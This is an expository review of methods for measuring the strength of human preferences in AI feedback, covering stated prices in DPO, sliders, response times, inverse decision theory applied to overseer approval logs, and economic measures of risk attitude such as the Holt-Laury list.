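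A model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on picks. This suggests that the prices contain more than noise, although the comparison favours the first model because it was trained to predict prices. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict Bradley-Terry because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument seems weaker, because the Bradley-Terry formula implies logistic noise in judgments of a single pair but does not restrict how the sizes of improvements vary from pair to pair.

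Their most direct test compared the trained result with labellers' preferences between whole models. In each of 401 cases, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. She first gave a pick and a price for each prompt. Ordinary DPO, which used the picks, and the price-based version then each set a mix of the two models. The price-based version put more weight on the model she preferred in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

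The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the price-based version was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller liked both models equally, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, the price-based version was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that stated prices help with trade-offs between a few prompts, but the gap may be somewhat inflated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

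With simulated labels from an existing reward model, the price-based method achieved 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO in training a 7-billion-parameter language model. The labels were the exact differences in reward, so the result indicates how much perfect cardinal labels would help.

The results of training the same language model on the real prices are harder to interpret. The table shows how often each method favoured the labeller's preferred answer in held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The parameter β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Whitfill and Slocum set β to 0.1 for their main results.

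| β | Picks: all pairs equal | Prices: all pairs equal | Picks: pairs weighted by price | Prices: pairs weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

The price-based method does better at every setting when expensive pairs are given more weight, as expected if it prioritises them. But at the main setting both methods barely beat guessing when all pairs count equally, and at the highest β both do worse than guessing. The size of the advantage also varies greatly with β. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost the great majority of the comparisons.

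They used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the held-out pairs. Training on prices did better on pairs where one answer had better substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs where one had better style (55.6% against 66.7%). This fits their explanation that part of the training in ordinary DPO goes to unimportant improvements. They report no significance tests for any results from training on real prices.

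### What a stated price assumes

The labellers stated prices but never paid them, so their answers may differ from what they would actually pay, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. Answers to imaginary gambles raise a similar question. Whitfill and Slocum justify using stated prices by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, lower than the factor of two or three that many economists had expected, but some ratios were far higher.

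Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error if everyone overstated every price by 35%, but it can't correct overstatement that varies with the size of the improvement. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), a meta-analysis of 77 studies, found that hypothetical bias is greater for more valuable products. Suppose an overseer overstates the value of a $1 improvement by 20% and a $100 improvement by 50%. She will name prices of $1.20 and $150, so even after normalisation the second improvement will appear to be 125 times as valuable as the first instead of 100 times.

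The same research supports asking for a price outright, although marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods, which infer prices from other answers, were more accurate. According to the Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, a summary of Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis, indirect methods overstated real willingness to pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. But the meta-analysis covered consumer goods, which people are used to buying. Few people have ever bought a single chatbot answer, let alone one to a stranger's question. A labeller's price for safe medical advice probably depends on whether she imagines herself as the patient.

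The proof that prices lead to the right model also assumes that the overseer's utility is linear in money, meaning that each dollar is worth the same to her however many she has already spent. This is reasonable for small amounts but fails when the stakes are high, because she cannot pay more than she has.

To see how much this could matter, suppose an overseer has wealth W and her utility is the logarithm of her money plus the value u of the answer. She is willing to pay up to the point where ln(W − w) + u = ln W, so her price is

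w = W(1 − e^(−u))

With $10,000, she would pay about $100 for an improvement worth 0.01 and just under $10,000 for one worth 10. The second is 1,000 times as valuable, but she would pay only about 100 times as much for it. Someone ten times richer would pay ten times as much for each. Normalisation would remove that difference, but not the compression of the largest stakes. Limited wealth therefore shrinks differences that hypothetical bias tends to exaggerate, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

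### Sliders and grades

People can also report how strongly they prefer something without naming a price. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot movements on a slider that ran from −1, a strong preference for one, through 0 to 1, a strong preference for the other. They assumed that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end of the bar. If the largest possible difference in the task is 10, a user who reaches the end at 70% of that would put the slider at 1 for any difference of 7 or more, and at 0.5 for a difference of 3.5. A user who reaches the end only at 10 would put it at 0.35 for the same 3.5. The algorithm estimates where the user reaches the end, together with the weights on the features of the movement.

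In simulated driving, after 20 questions chosen to be informative, the estimated weights matched the true ones more closely with sliders than with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with the choice. Wilde and colleagues then asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Slider answers led to better predictions of each person's further slider answers. However, participants did not rate the resulting robot movements significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. Because their answers were noisy, the researchers set the noise at 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation.

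The main weakness of using a slider to measure stakes is that it has a maximum. An overseer comparing two nearly identical letters may push it all the way for a missing comma, and she can push it no further for a lethal drug dose. Wilde and colleagues avoided this problem by working within one task, where the largest difference gives the slider a common meaning, but a reward model for a chatbot has to cover both the letter and the dose.

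Graded preference scales, on which an overseer marks her preference as slight or clear, share this problem, and a rating of 1 out of 5 also does not mean a fifth as much as a rating of 5 (Whitfill and Slocum). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) raises the concern that people struggle to score the strength of their preferences accurately, and proposes asking them which of two preferences is stronger. These judgements determine the margin, which is the gap in reward that training should put between the two answers in a pair. The method improved both the ranking of existing answers and the quality of generated ones, but there was a trade-off between the two.

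This kind of question also gets around the impossibility theorem. Dora and Emma label every pair of answers alike, but they would disagree if asked whether the medical correction matters more than the spelling correction. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, in theory and under fairly mild assumptions, enough comparisons between differences determine the whole utility function up to its zero point and unit. The overseer never has to name a number, but she does have to compare improvements across unrelated prompts, which may also be difficult.

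### How quickly people choose

Response times require no extra question at all. Psychologists have long observed that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and they explain this with the drift-diffusion model. A person weighing two options accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. She chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at a or −a. A more cautious person has a higher boundary, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The model predicts both the probability of picking A and the average decision time:

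P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and average time = tanh(av) / (av) × a²

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a scale set by the boundary. In the second, tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 as av grows. With a boundary of 1 and a utility difference of 3, a person picks the better option 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. If the difference doubles to 6, the probability rises only to 99.999% but the time halves to 0.17, so timing is much more informative than choice when preferences are strong.

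*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a simple estimator. It scores each choice as 1 or −1, divides the average choice by the average decision time to get v/a, and then fits the feature weights by linear regression. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, this identified a person's favourite option more reliably than using choices alone. The simulated answers came from drift-diffusion models fitted to each participant, so they matched the method's assumptions by construction. The researchers warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where attention varies.

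Response times could also help when overseers disagree. Comparisons alone cannot always reveal their average utility, but Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that comparisons and response times together can, even if each anonymous person answers only once. They convert each response time into a weight so that the weight multiplied by the choice equals, on average, the person's utility difference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that labels alone cannot always reveal a new overseer's reward function, and that adding response times solves this problem.

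In the Pell Grant example, the wealthier students prefer essay tips by 2 points and the poorer ones prefer the grant answer by 19. With a boundary of 1, the poorer students would decide about nine times as fast, which would reveal their stronger preference even though there are fewer of them. If the grant were worth 2,000 to them instead of 20, they would have to decide about a hundred times faster still. In practice, the time they need to read and click would hide that difference.

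Echenique and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. They tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Using response times and 5,000 anonymous choices, its estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Because choices alone already came so close to 1, response times could add only a small improvement in this test.

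A more basic problem with using response times to measure stakes is that they also depend on how hard the options are to judge. An overseer can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a drug dose. Under the drift-diffusion model, a quicker choice implies a larger difference in utility, so the spelling correction would appear more important. The model seems best suited to choices between familiar options, such as two snacks, where people don't have to work out which is better before they know which they want.

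Kaufmann and colleagues tried to reduce such distortions by comparing response times only between choices by the same person. Their method, ResponseRank, trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the choices that the person made faster, and uses only the order of the times. On simulated data, it needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments from 227 crowdworkers that, unlike most preference datasets, includes response times.

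Response times were not a useful signal there, perhaps partly because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, so the recorded time covered more than the choice. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the times with the workers' own ratings of "slight" or "clear", accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 0.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The level of agreement among the four people who judged each pair was the best signal, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. This gain is not evidence that the model had learned how much each improvement matters, because RewardBench 2 tests whether a model identifies the better answer, and four people will usually agree on that whether the worse answer contains a spelling slip or dangerous advice.

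## Inferring the cost of errors from decisions made under uncertainty

We learn little about how much is at stake from an overseer's choice between two answers if she can easily see which is better. Her decisions are more informative when she doesn't know the right answer. For example, if she can't tell whether a database migration will lose data, she has to risk either making a needless backup or losing data. The probability of data loss at which she starts asking for backups shows how bad she considers losing data compared with making a needless backup.

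Inverse decision theory infers a person's losses from the probabilities and what she did, whereas ordinary decision theory uses her losses and the probabilities to work out what she should do. If a given decision rule is the best one, the losses must be among those that would make it the best. The method comes from medicine, where decision theory could help doctors choose treatments, but doctors find it very hard to assign numerical values to health outcomes. Swartz, Cox and colleagues proposed it in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* as a way to find bounds on the relative costs in medical decisions, and applied it to screening for precancerous changes of the cervix. They followed this with a journal article, *Inverse decision theory*, in 2006.

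In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) asked how many decisions an observer needs to see to estimate one person's losses, and whether the method still works when that person decides imperfectly. Their paper is purely theoretical.

### From four costs to one number

An overseer must either act or hold back, and either choice can be right or wrong, so there are four costs. In the database example, acting means asking for a backup. Let D be the cost of the delay and L the cost of losing the data.

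| Decision | Immediate migration would go well | Immediate migration would lose the data |
|---|---|---|
| Act (back up first) | D | D |
| Hold (migrate at once) | 0 | L |

The overseer chooses the row but cannot influence the column. We can therefore subtract the cost of the correct decision from both entries in a column without changing which decision is better. In the left column, the correct decision is to hold, which costs nothing, so the entries stay the same. In the right column, it is to act, which costs D, so the entry for acting becomes 0 and the entry for holding becomes L − D. The two remaining costs are D for a false alarm and L − D for a miss.

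If we then choose the unit so that these two costs add up to 1, a single parameter describes them both:

c = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any table of four costs reduces to this one parameter, unless the costs of the two errors sum to zero.

Now let q be the probability that an immediate migration would lose the data. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its average cost is (1 − q)c. Holding is a mistake with probability q, so its average cost is q(1 − c). Acting is at least as good as holding when

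(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c)

The term −qc cancels from both sides, leaving c ≤ q. An overseer who minimises her expected cost therefore acts when the probability is at least c. Since c also describes her costs, an observer can infer them from the probability at which she starts to act.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the same reasoning in the ordinary direction, from costs that the researchers specify to decisions. In one example, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80. At a probability of 0.30, acting costs 0.70 × 20 = 14 on average and holding costs 0.30 × 80 = 24, so acting is better. Here c is 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2, and 0.30 is above it. Someone who saw only the probability and the decision could conclude that c is at most 0.30, but not that it is 0.2.

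### A loss worth twenty delays

If an overseer demands a backup whenever the chance of losing the data is 5% or more, her c is 0.05. In the database example, c = D / (D + L − D) = D/L, so L = 20D. She treats losing the data as 20 times as bad as the delay, so a 5% chance of losing it is as bad, on average, as one delay. The cost of a miss is 19 delays rather than 20, because the right decision would also have meant a delay.

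A real log of decisions would give a range instead of an exact figure. If she let the agent migrate at risks of 1%, 3% and 4%, and asked for a backup at 6%, 20% and 60%, then c is above 4% and at most 6%. This means she considers the loss about 17 to 25 times as bad as a delay.

The ratio alone does not show how much is at stake, but the delay can serve as a common unit for comparing different decisions. Suppose the agent also sends invoices, and she asks for a check that takes as long as the backup whenever the chance of a faulty batch is at least 50%. If the check catches every fault, a faulty batch is as bad to her as two delays, and losing the database is ten times as bad as a faulty batch. A cost that recurs in many decisions can provide a common unit if it matters equally in each of them. Whitfill and Slocum showed that choices between answers to the same prompt cannot provide one.

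### Why clear cases teach nothing

In that log, the decisions at 20% and 60% added no information about c, because the backup at 6% had already shown that c was no higher than 6%. Cases without uncertainty are even less informative. If the overseer knows whether the data will be lost, she asks for a backup when it will and lets the agent migrate when it won't, whether she values the data at 2 delays or 2,000. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can recover c from such cases, no matter how many it observes. They point out that this contradicts the intuition that uncertainty makes a person's preferences harder to learn.

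To see how many decisions an observer needs, suppose we want to know c to within ε. The estimate can be further off than that only if no observed case falls within ε above c, or none falls within ε below it. Let p_c measure how densely the cases lie around c, so that a new case falls in each of these two bands with probability at least p_c ε. The chance that m cases all miss a particular band is then at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−p_c ε m). With two bands to cover, the chance of failure stays below δ if

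m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

If the risks in the log are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, p_c is 1, and estimating c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes ln(40)/0.01, or about 369 decisions. If the risks are spread evenly between 0% and 10% and c lies in that range, p_c is 10 and 37 decisions are enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The number of decisions required is therefore Θ(1/(p_c ε)).

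Estimating c to within 0.01 is accurate enough for an overseer who switches at 5%, but not for Beth, who values the data at 400 delays and so has a c of 0.0025. We would know only that her c is below 0.0125, so the data could be worth 80 delays to her or any larger number. To narrow this to between about 333 and 500 delays, we need c to within 0.0005, which takes 7,378 decisions if the risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The method therefore needs the most data to estimate how serious an error is when the error is most serious, unless the log has many cases with very small risks.

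### Overseers who use only some of the evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the overseer makes the best possible use of all the evidence. Laidlaw and Russell relax this by letting her choose the best rule from a restricted set. For example, she might look at the size of a database but not at the age of the server. Suppose four kinds of migration are equally common and have these chances of losing data:

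| Database | New server | Old server | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Average | 1.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

An overseer who judges risk only by a database's size, and whose costs imply a risk threshold of 5%, will ask for a backup of every large database and no small one. She will therefore demand a backup of a large database with a 2% risk but not of a small one with a 5% risk. No single threshold on the true risks can explain both decisions.

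If the developer knows that she looks only at size, they can replace the risk in each case with the average for databases of that size. They can then infer from her decisions that c is above 3% and at most 8%, so the data is worth between about 12 and 33 delays to her. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this correction works for other known sets of rules if the rules are nested, meaning that lowering c only adds cases in which she acts. The number of decisions required follows the same formula, except that p_c now measures the density of the corrected probabilities.

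A developer who doesn't know which evidence the overseer uses must infer that from her decisions too. In the table, a small database on an old server and a large one on a new server help the developer do this. An overseer who looks only at size asks for a backup of the large database but not the small one, and an overseer who looks only at age may do the reverse. If the log contained only small databases on new servers and large ones on old servers, the two overseers could make the same decisions. Those decisions would still imply a c between 3% and 8% for the overseer who looks at size, and between 1.5% and 9.5% for the one who looks at age.

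Laidlaw and Russell prove that, under some further technical conditions, c can be recovered even when the set of rules is unknown. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error in the estimate of c takes four times as many decisions rather than twice as many.

Laidlaw and Russell show that we cannot identify c by assuming only that the overseer's decisions are nearly optimal, meaning that their average cost is close to the lowest possible. Suppose an overseer who values the data at 20 delays asks for backups from 6% upward instead of 5%. At a risk of 5.5%, she lets the agent migrate at an average cost of 1.1 delays, when a backup would have caused a single delay. Her mistake adds only a tenth of a delay, so her decisions are nearly optimal, but they are exactly those of someone who values the data at about 17 delays. Knowing that an overseer ignores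 the server's age is more useful, because we can then predict which way her decisions will be wrong in each case.

### Choosing borderline cases

A developer can look for borderline cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, have a computer choose each case based on the answers so far. It starts with a case at 50%. If the overseer acts, c is at most 50%, so the next case is at 25%. If she holds, the next is at 75%. Each answer halves the remaining range, so six answers are enough to estimate c to within 0.01, compared with 369 for evenly spread cases. Robertson and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better on average if all thresholds are equally likely at the start, the overseer always follows her threshold, and the computer can find a case at any probability it needs.

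People sometimes answer incorrectly, and if the computer simply halved the range after each answer, one mistake would permanently exclude the true threshold. The computer therefore adjusts the probability of each threshold instead of discarding half the range. If it assumes that 75% of answers are correct, it multiplies the probability of the thresholds each answer supports by 1.5 and that of the others by 0.5. When the overseer's reliability is unknown, the computer presents several cases with about the same risk and uses the majority answer.

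The voting method requires only that the overseer becomes more likely to act as the probability rises. A group of overseers with different thresholds also meets this condition, and the method then finds their median threshold. According to Robertson and colleagues, nobody in the group gains by misreporting her decisions, which is an advantage over the Borda count that pooled comparisons produce. But the median is also insensitive to a minority with a great deal to lose. If nine overseers switch at 5% and the tenth, whose medical records are in the database, switches at 0.1%, the estimate is 5%.

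Robertson and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers, not human subjects. In one experiment, based on a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, the simulated decision-makers used a random 15 of the 30 features. After 15 decisions, the average error in the estimated threshold was 0.063 with chosen cases and 0.176 without them. After 30 decisions, the errors were 0.046 and 0.174. Choosing cases greatly reduced the error, but 0.046 is still almost as large as the threshold of an overseer who switches at 0.05.

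Human overseers may also struggle with the cases the computer selects. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that borderline cases are harder to answer. Answers in the voting method also become less reliable as cases approach the threshold, so the computer has to repeat its questions most often where it needs the most precision.

### Why not simply ask?

Developers could ask an overseer how many delays would be as bad as losing a database. Less directly, they could show her how often two systems make each kind of error and ask which system she prefers. For example, she might choose between a system with 40 needless backups and one lost database a year and a system with 20 needless backups and two lost databases. Robertson and colleagues argue that people find such abstract comparisons harder than deciding individual cases. Like Laidlaw and Russell, they cite this difference, the description-experience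 gap, as a reason to learn from decisions.

The argument seems plausible for an overseer who approves migrations every week and has never thought about her exchange rate. However, psychologists also use the term for a difference in how people treat rare events, depending on whether they read the odds or learned them from experience. An overseer who sees "5% risk of data loss" on a screen is working from a description, so her decisions might differ from those of a colleague who has watched hundreds of migrations and seen some fail. Observing her decisions means she doesn't have to describe her trade-off, but it doesn't remove this second difference.

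### What an oversight log would need

Neither Laidlaw and Russell nor Robertson and colleagues tested their methods on people who oversee AI systems, so applying them there is a proposal. The decisions would be easy to collect if an agent already has to ask permission before risky steps. The log would have to include approvals as well as refusals, because the highest risk the overseer approves gives the lower bound on c.

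The log would also need cases on both sides of the overseer's threshold. Suppose the agent asks for permission only when it estimates a risk of at least 10%, and the overseer demands a backup every time. The log shows that the data is worth at least 10 delays to her, but no number of such cases would give an upper limit. To find one, the developer would have to send her some cases that the agent would normally handle alone. Those cases would take up her time, and they would be useful only if she considered them as seriously as the rest.

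Each entry should also record how long the backup would take, since a ten-minute backup and a three-hour one imply different values of c. Pooling them would blur the threshold even if the overseer were perfectly consistent. Recording what she saw on her screen would help with the restricted rules, because she cannot have used a server's age if nobody showed it to her.

The hardest item to log is her probability. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probabilities on which the person acts. Without them, a request for a backup could mean that she considers the loss very serious or very likely, and the observer cannot tell which from one decision. Using the agent's own estimate instead can mislead the developer, because she might not believe it. Suppose she values the data at 20 delays but thinks that the true risk is always five times what the agent reports. She will ask for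 a backup whenever the agent reports a risk of at least 1%, and the developer will conclude that the data is worth 100 delays to her.

More generally, if she believes the risk is k times the recorded figure, the inferred loss is k times too large. Collecting more decisions doesn't expose the error, because her choices fit a threshold of 1% perfectly. If her trust in the agent varied from case to case, her decisions would look inconsistent, and the developer might notice that something was wrong.

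The developer should therefore ask for her probability estimate, preferably before she decides, so that she has less reason to choose a figure that justifies her decision. Her estimate does not have to be accurate for this purpose. Suppose she demands a backup whenever she believes the risk is 5%, and past records show that data is actually lost in only 1% of such cases. If she acts on her beliefs, the developer can still infer from her decisions that she values the data at 20 delays. An agent with better information about the risks should combine that value with its own probabilities and ask for far fewer backups than she does. If the developer instead used the 1% from the records, the agent would learn that the data is worth 100 delays and would be as overcautious as she is.

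Even Carol's sincere probability is not enough to infer her costs if she does not weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Her losses of 10 and 100 points imply a threshold of 10%, but she overweights small probabilities and asks for a backup at 1%. Inverse decision theory would therefore imply that the loss is at least 100 times as bad as a delay, although she considers it only 10 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell list the assumption of expected utility as a limitation of their analysis. For an overseer like Carol, the developer would need to measure her risk attitude separately before inferring costs from her decisions.

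## Measuring risk attitudes with gambles and self-reports

Carol demanded backups because she gives small chances a lot of weight, but her decisions about migrations alone could not show this. Economists and psychologists measure risk attitudes more directly, by offering people gambles with stated odds and payoffs or by asking them how willing they are to take risks. A developer could do the same with overseers.

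### The Holt-Laury list

A multiple price list is a column of choices between a safer option and a riskier one, in which the riskier option becomes more attractive from row to row. The row where a person switches to the riskier option indicates her risk attitude. The best-known list is from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). The safer option, A, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier option, B, pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rises by ten percentage points per row, so in the tenth row B pays $3.85 for certain. Subjects choose in every row, and the experimenters then pick one row at random and pay out the option the subject chose there.

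The table shows the four middle rows. The last two columns give the average of the square roots of the payoffs, which are the utilities of someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Average square root for A | Average square root for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
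| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

A risk-neutral person compares average payoffs, so she picks A four times and then switches to B. The person with square-root utility picks A six times.

To turn a switching point into a number, Holt and Laury use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

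The coefficient r is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Square-root utility corresponds to r = 0.5, and at r = 1 utility is logarithmic. Under this function, multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor never changes a person's choices.

Suppose an overseer picks A in the first six rows and B in the other four. If p is the chance of the higher prize, she finds the two options equally good when

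p(3.85^(1−r) − 2^(1−r)) = (1 − p)(1.6^(1−r) − 0.1^(1−r))

The left side is B's advantage if the higher prize comes up, and the right side is B's disadvantage if the lower one does, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. With p = 0.6, the equation holds at r = 0.41, so her choice of A in row 6 means r is at least 0.41. With p = 0.7, it holds at r = 0.68, so her choice of B in row 7 means r is at most 0.68.

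That range is wide, since her certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing would be about $31 at one end and $11 at the other. As with a single certainty equivalent, probability weighting could also be the cause. A person who values every dollar equally would switch in the same row if she treated a 60% chance as less than 45% and a 70% chance as more than that. To tell these two people apart, a developer would have to fit utilities and risk attitude jointly to choices that vary both odds and payoffs.

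Some people switch more than once. In the first list they completed, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects went back from B to A at least once. The researchers therefore counted each person's safe choices instead of looking for a single switching point.

### Three other ways to offer gambles

A list can also keep the gamble fixed and vary a sure amount, which measures the certainty equivalent directly. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, used such a list with 450 adults in Germany. In each of 20 rows, participants chose between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a sure amount, which rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. Someone who first takes the sure amount at €80 has a certainty equivalent between €70 and €80, well below the gamble's average payoff of €150. With constant relative risk aversion, r is then between 0.48 and 0.52.

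This range is much narrower than the one from Holt and Laury's list, but some of the precision is spurious because participants tended to switch at round numbers.

Lists are demanding to complete, and the range of values on them may influence where people switch. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on matching AI agents to their users' risk attitudes, discusses two simpler formats. In one, the overseer picks one lottery from each of a series of randomly chosen pairs. Each question is easy to understand, but the developer has to estimate the risk attitude from the answers. Suppose an overseer prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under constant relative risk aversion, her r is at least 0.24. If she then prefers an 80% chance of $100 to a sure $50, her r is at most 0.68. A third random pair might or might not narrow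 this range, and if an answer contradicted earlier ones, the developer would have to assume some rate of error.

The other format is a single choice from an ordered menu. In one of their examples, the options are a 10% chance of $100, an even chance of $10 or $1, and a sure $4. The average payoffs are $10, $5.50 and $4. With the same utility function, a person picks the first option if her r is below about 0.23, the sure $4 if it is above about 0.63, and the middle option otherwise. This format is quick, but one question sorts people into only three groups. Retirement savers face a similar menu when they choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

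### Real and imaginary money

Holt and Laury also had people complete the list with all payoffs multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes for cash and sometimes hypothetically. In the largest version, option A paid $180 or $144 and option B paid $346.50 or $9.

In the first experiment, subjects always completed a low-stakes list before the high-stakes one, so practice might have changed their answers. In a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2005) removed this problem by giving each person only one list. The table shows the average number of safe choices in both experiments, where a risk-neutral person would make four.

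| Payoffs multiplied by | 2002: real money | 2002: hypothetical | 2005: real money | 2005: hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | – | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 | – | – |
| 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 | – | – |

People became clearly more cautious as the stakes rose when the money was real, but hardly changed when it was hypothetical. Only 18 people completed the largest version, but six of them chose A in each of the first nine rows. In the ninth row, they gave up a 90% chance of $346.50 to avoid a 10% chance of getting only $9.

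The share of people classed as risk-averse also depends on the stakes. On the original list, about two thirds of subjects were risk-averse, 26% were risk-neutral and 8% were risk-seeking. With payoffs 20 times larger, 81% were risk-averse when the money was real and 56% when it was hypothetical. In the German experiment, which also used real money, about 78% were risk-averse.

When the stakes were small, people gave almost the same answers whether the money was real or hypothetical, so a developer may not need to pay overseers to find out how they treat a few dollars. But a hypothetical question about a catastrophe, such as losing a company's database, may make overseers seem more willing to take risks than they would be with a real database, and nobody can check this by making the stakes real.

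### Asking how willing people are to take risks

The simplest method is to ask people directly about their attitude to risk instead of offering them gambles. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked people whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them, on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Dohmen and colleagues analysed about 22,000 people's answers from 2004. The average was 4.4 and the most common answer was 5, but people used the whole scale, and about 7% chose 0.

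To test whether these answers predict people's choices, Dohmen and colleagues put the same question to the 450 people who later completed the €300 list. On average, people who called themselves more willing to take risks also required larger sure amounts to give up the gamble. The relationship remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for many personal characteristics.

Self-reports were also only weakly related to switching points. The coefficient and spread reported for the simplest regression imply that they explained only about 5% of the variation. Researchers can therefore use the question to tell whether one large group is bolder than another, but not to predict with much accuracy how a particular overseer would choose between gambles.

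The panel also asked about willingness to take risks in five specific areas: driving, finance, sport and leisure, career, and health. Correlations between the answers were typically near 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues found that a single component explained about 60% of the variation in the five answers and the general one. This suggests that a general trait exists, although some of the overlap may only reflect how people use scales, since all six questions had the same format and appeared in the same survey.

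The remaining variation is associated with differences in behaviour. The next table shows how much more common four kinds of behaviour were among people whose answer was one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, gender and income.

| Behaviour | Overall share | General question | Question about the matching area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns stocks | 34% | +2.9 points | +11.7 points (finance) |
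| Takes part in sport | 66% | +6.1 points | +14.3 points (sport and leisure) |
| Is self-employed | 8% | +2.4 points | +3.6 points (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 points | +6.0 points (health) |

The general question was the best all-round predictor because it helped predict every behaviour, but the question about the matching area always predicted better. Answers about financial risk had no detectable relationship with smoking. A developer who wants to know how an overseer feels about risky database migrations should probably ask about them specifically.

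A self-report can also reflect beliefs about danger. Someone who thinks roads are deadly may say that she avoids risks when driving, even if she would accept the same odds of harm elsewhere. The German lottery did not have this problem because it stated the odds.

### Who is more cautious depends on the method

Different methods of measuring risk aversion often rank people in different orders, so a developer cannot always convert one method's coefficients into another's. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compares Holt and Laury's list with a method that does not assume a particular utility function. The two methods differed considerably in whom they classified as more risk-averse. The second method also produced higher estimates of risk aversion, closer to what researchers observe outside the laboratory, and its results did not change when the stakes were five times as high.

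The same person can appear risk-averse or risk-seeking about the same gamble, depending on whether she is buying or selling it. Holt and Laury point out that people tend to name low prices when buying a lottery ticket and high prices when selling one. Suppose someone would pay at most $35 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, but would not sell it for less than $60. The average payoff is $50, so she appears risk-averse as a buyer and risk-seeking as a seller. To avoid this effect, Holt and Laury had subjects choose between lotteries instead of naming prices.

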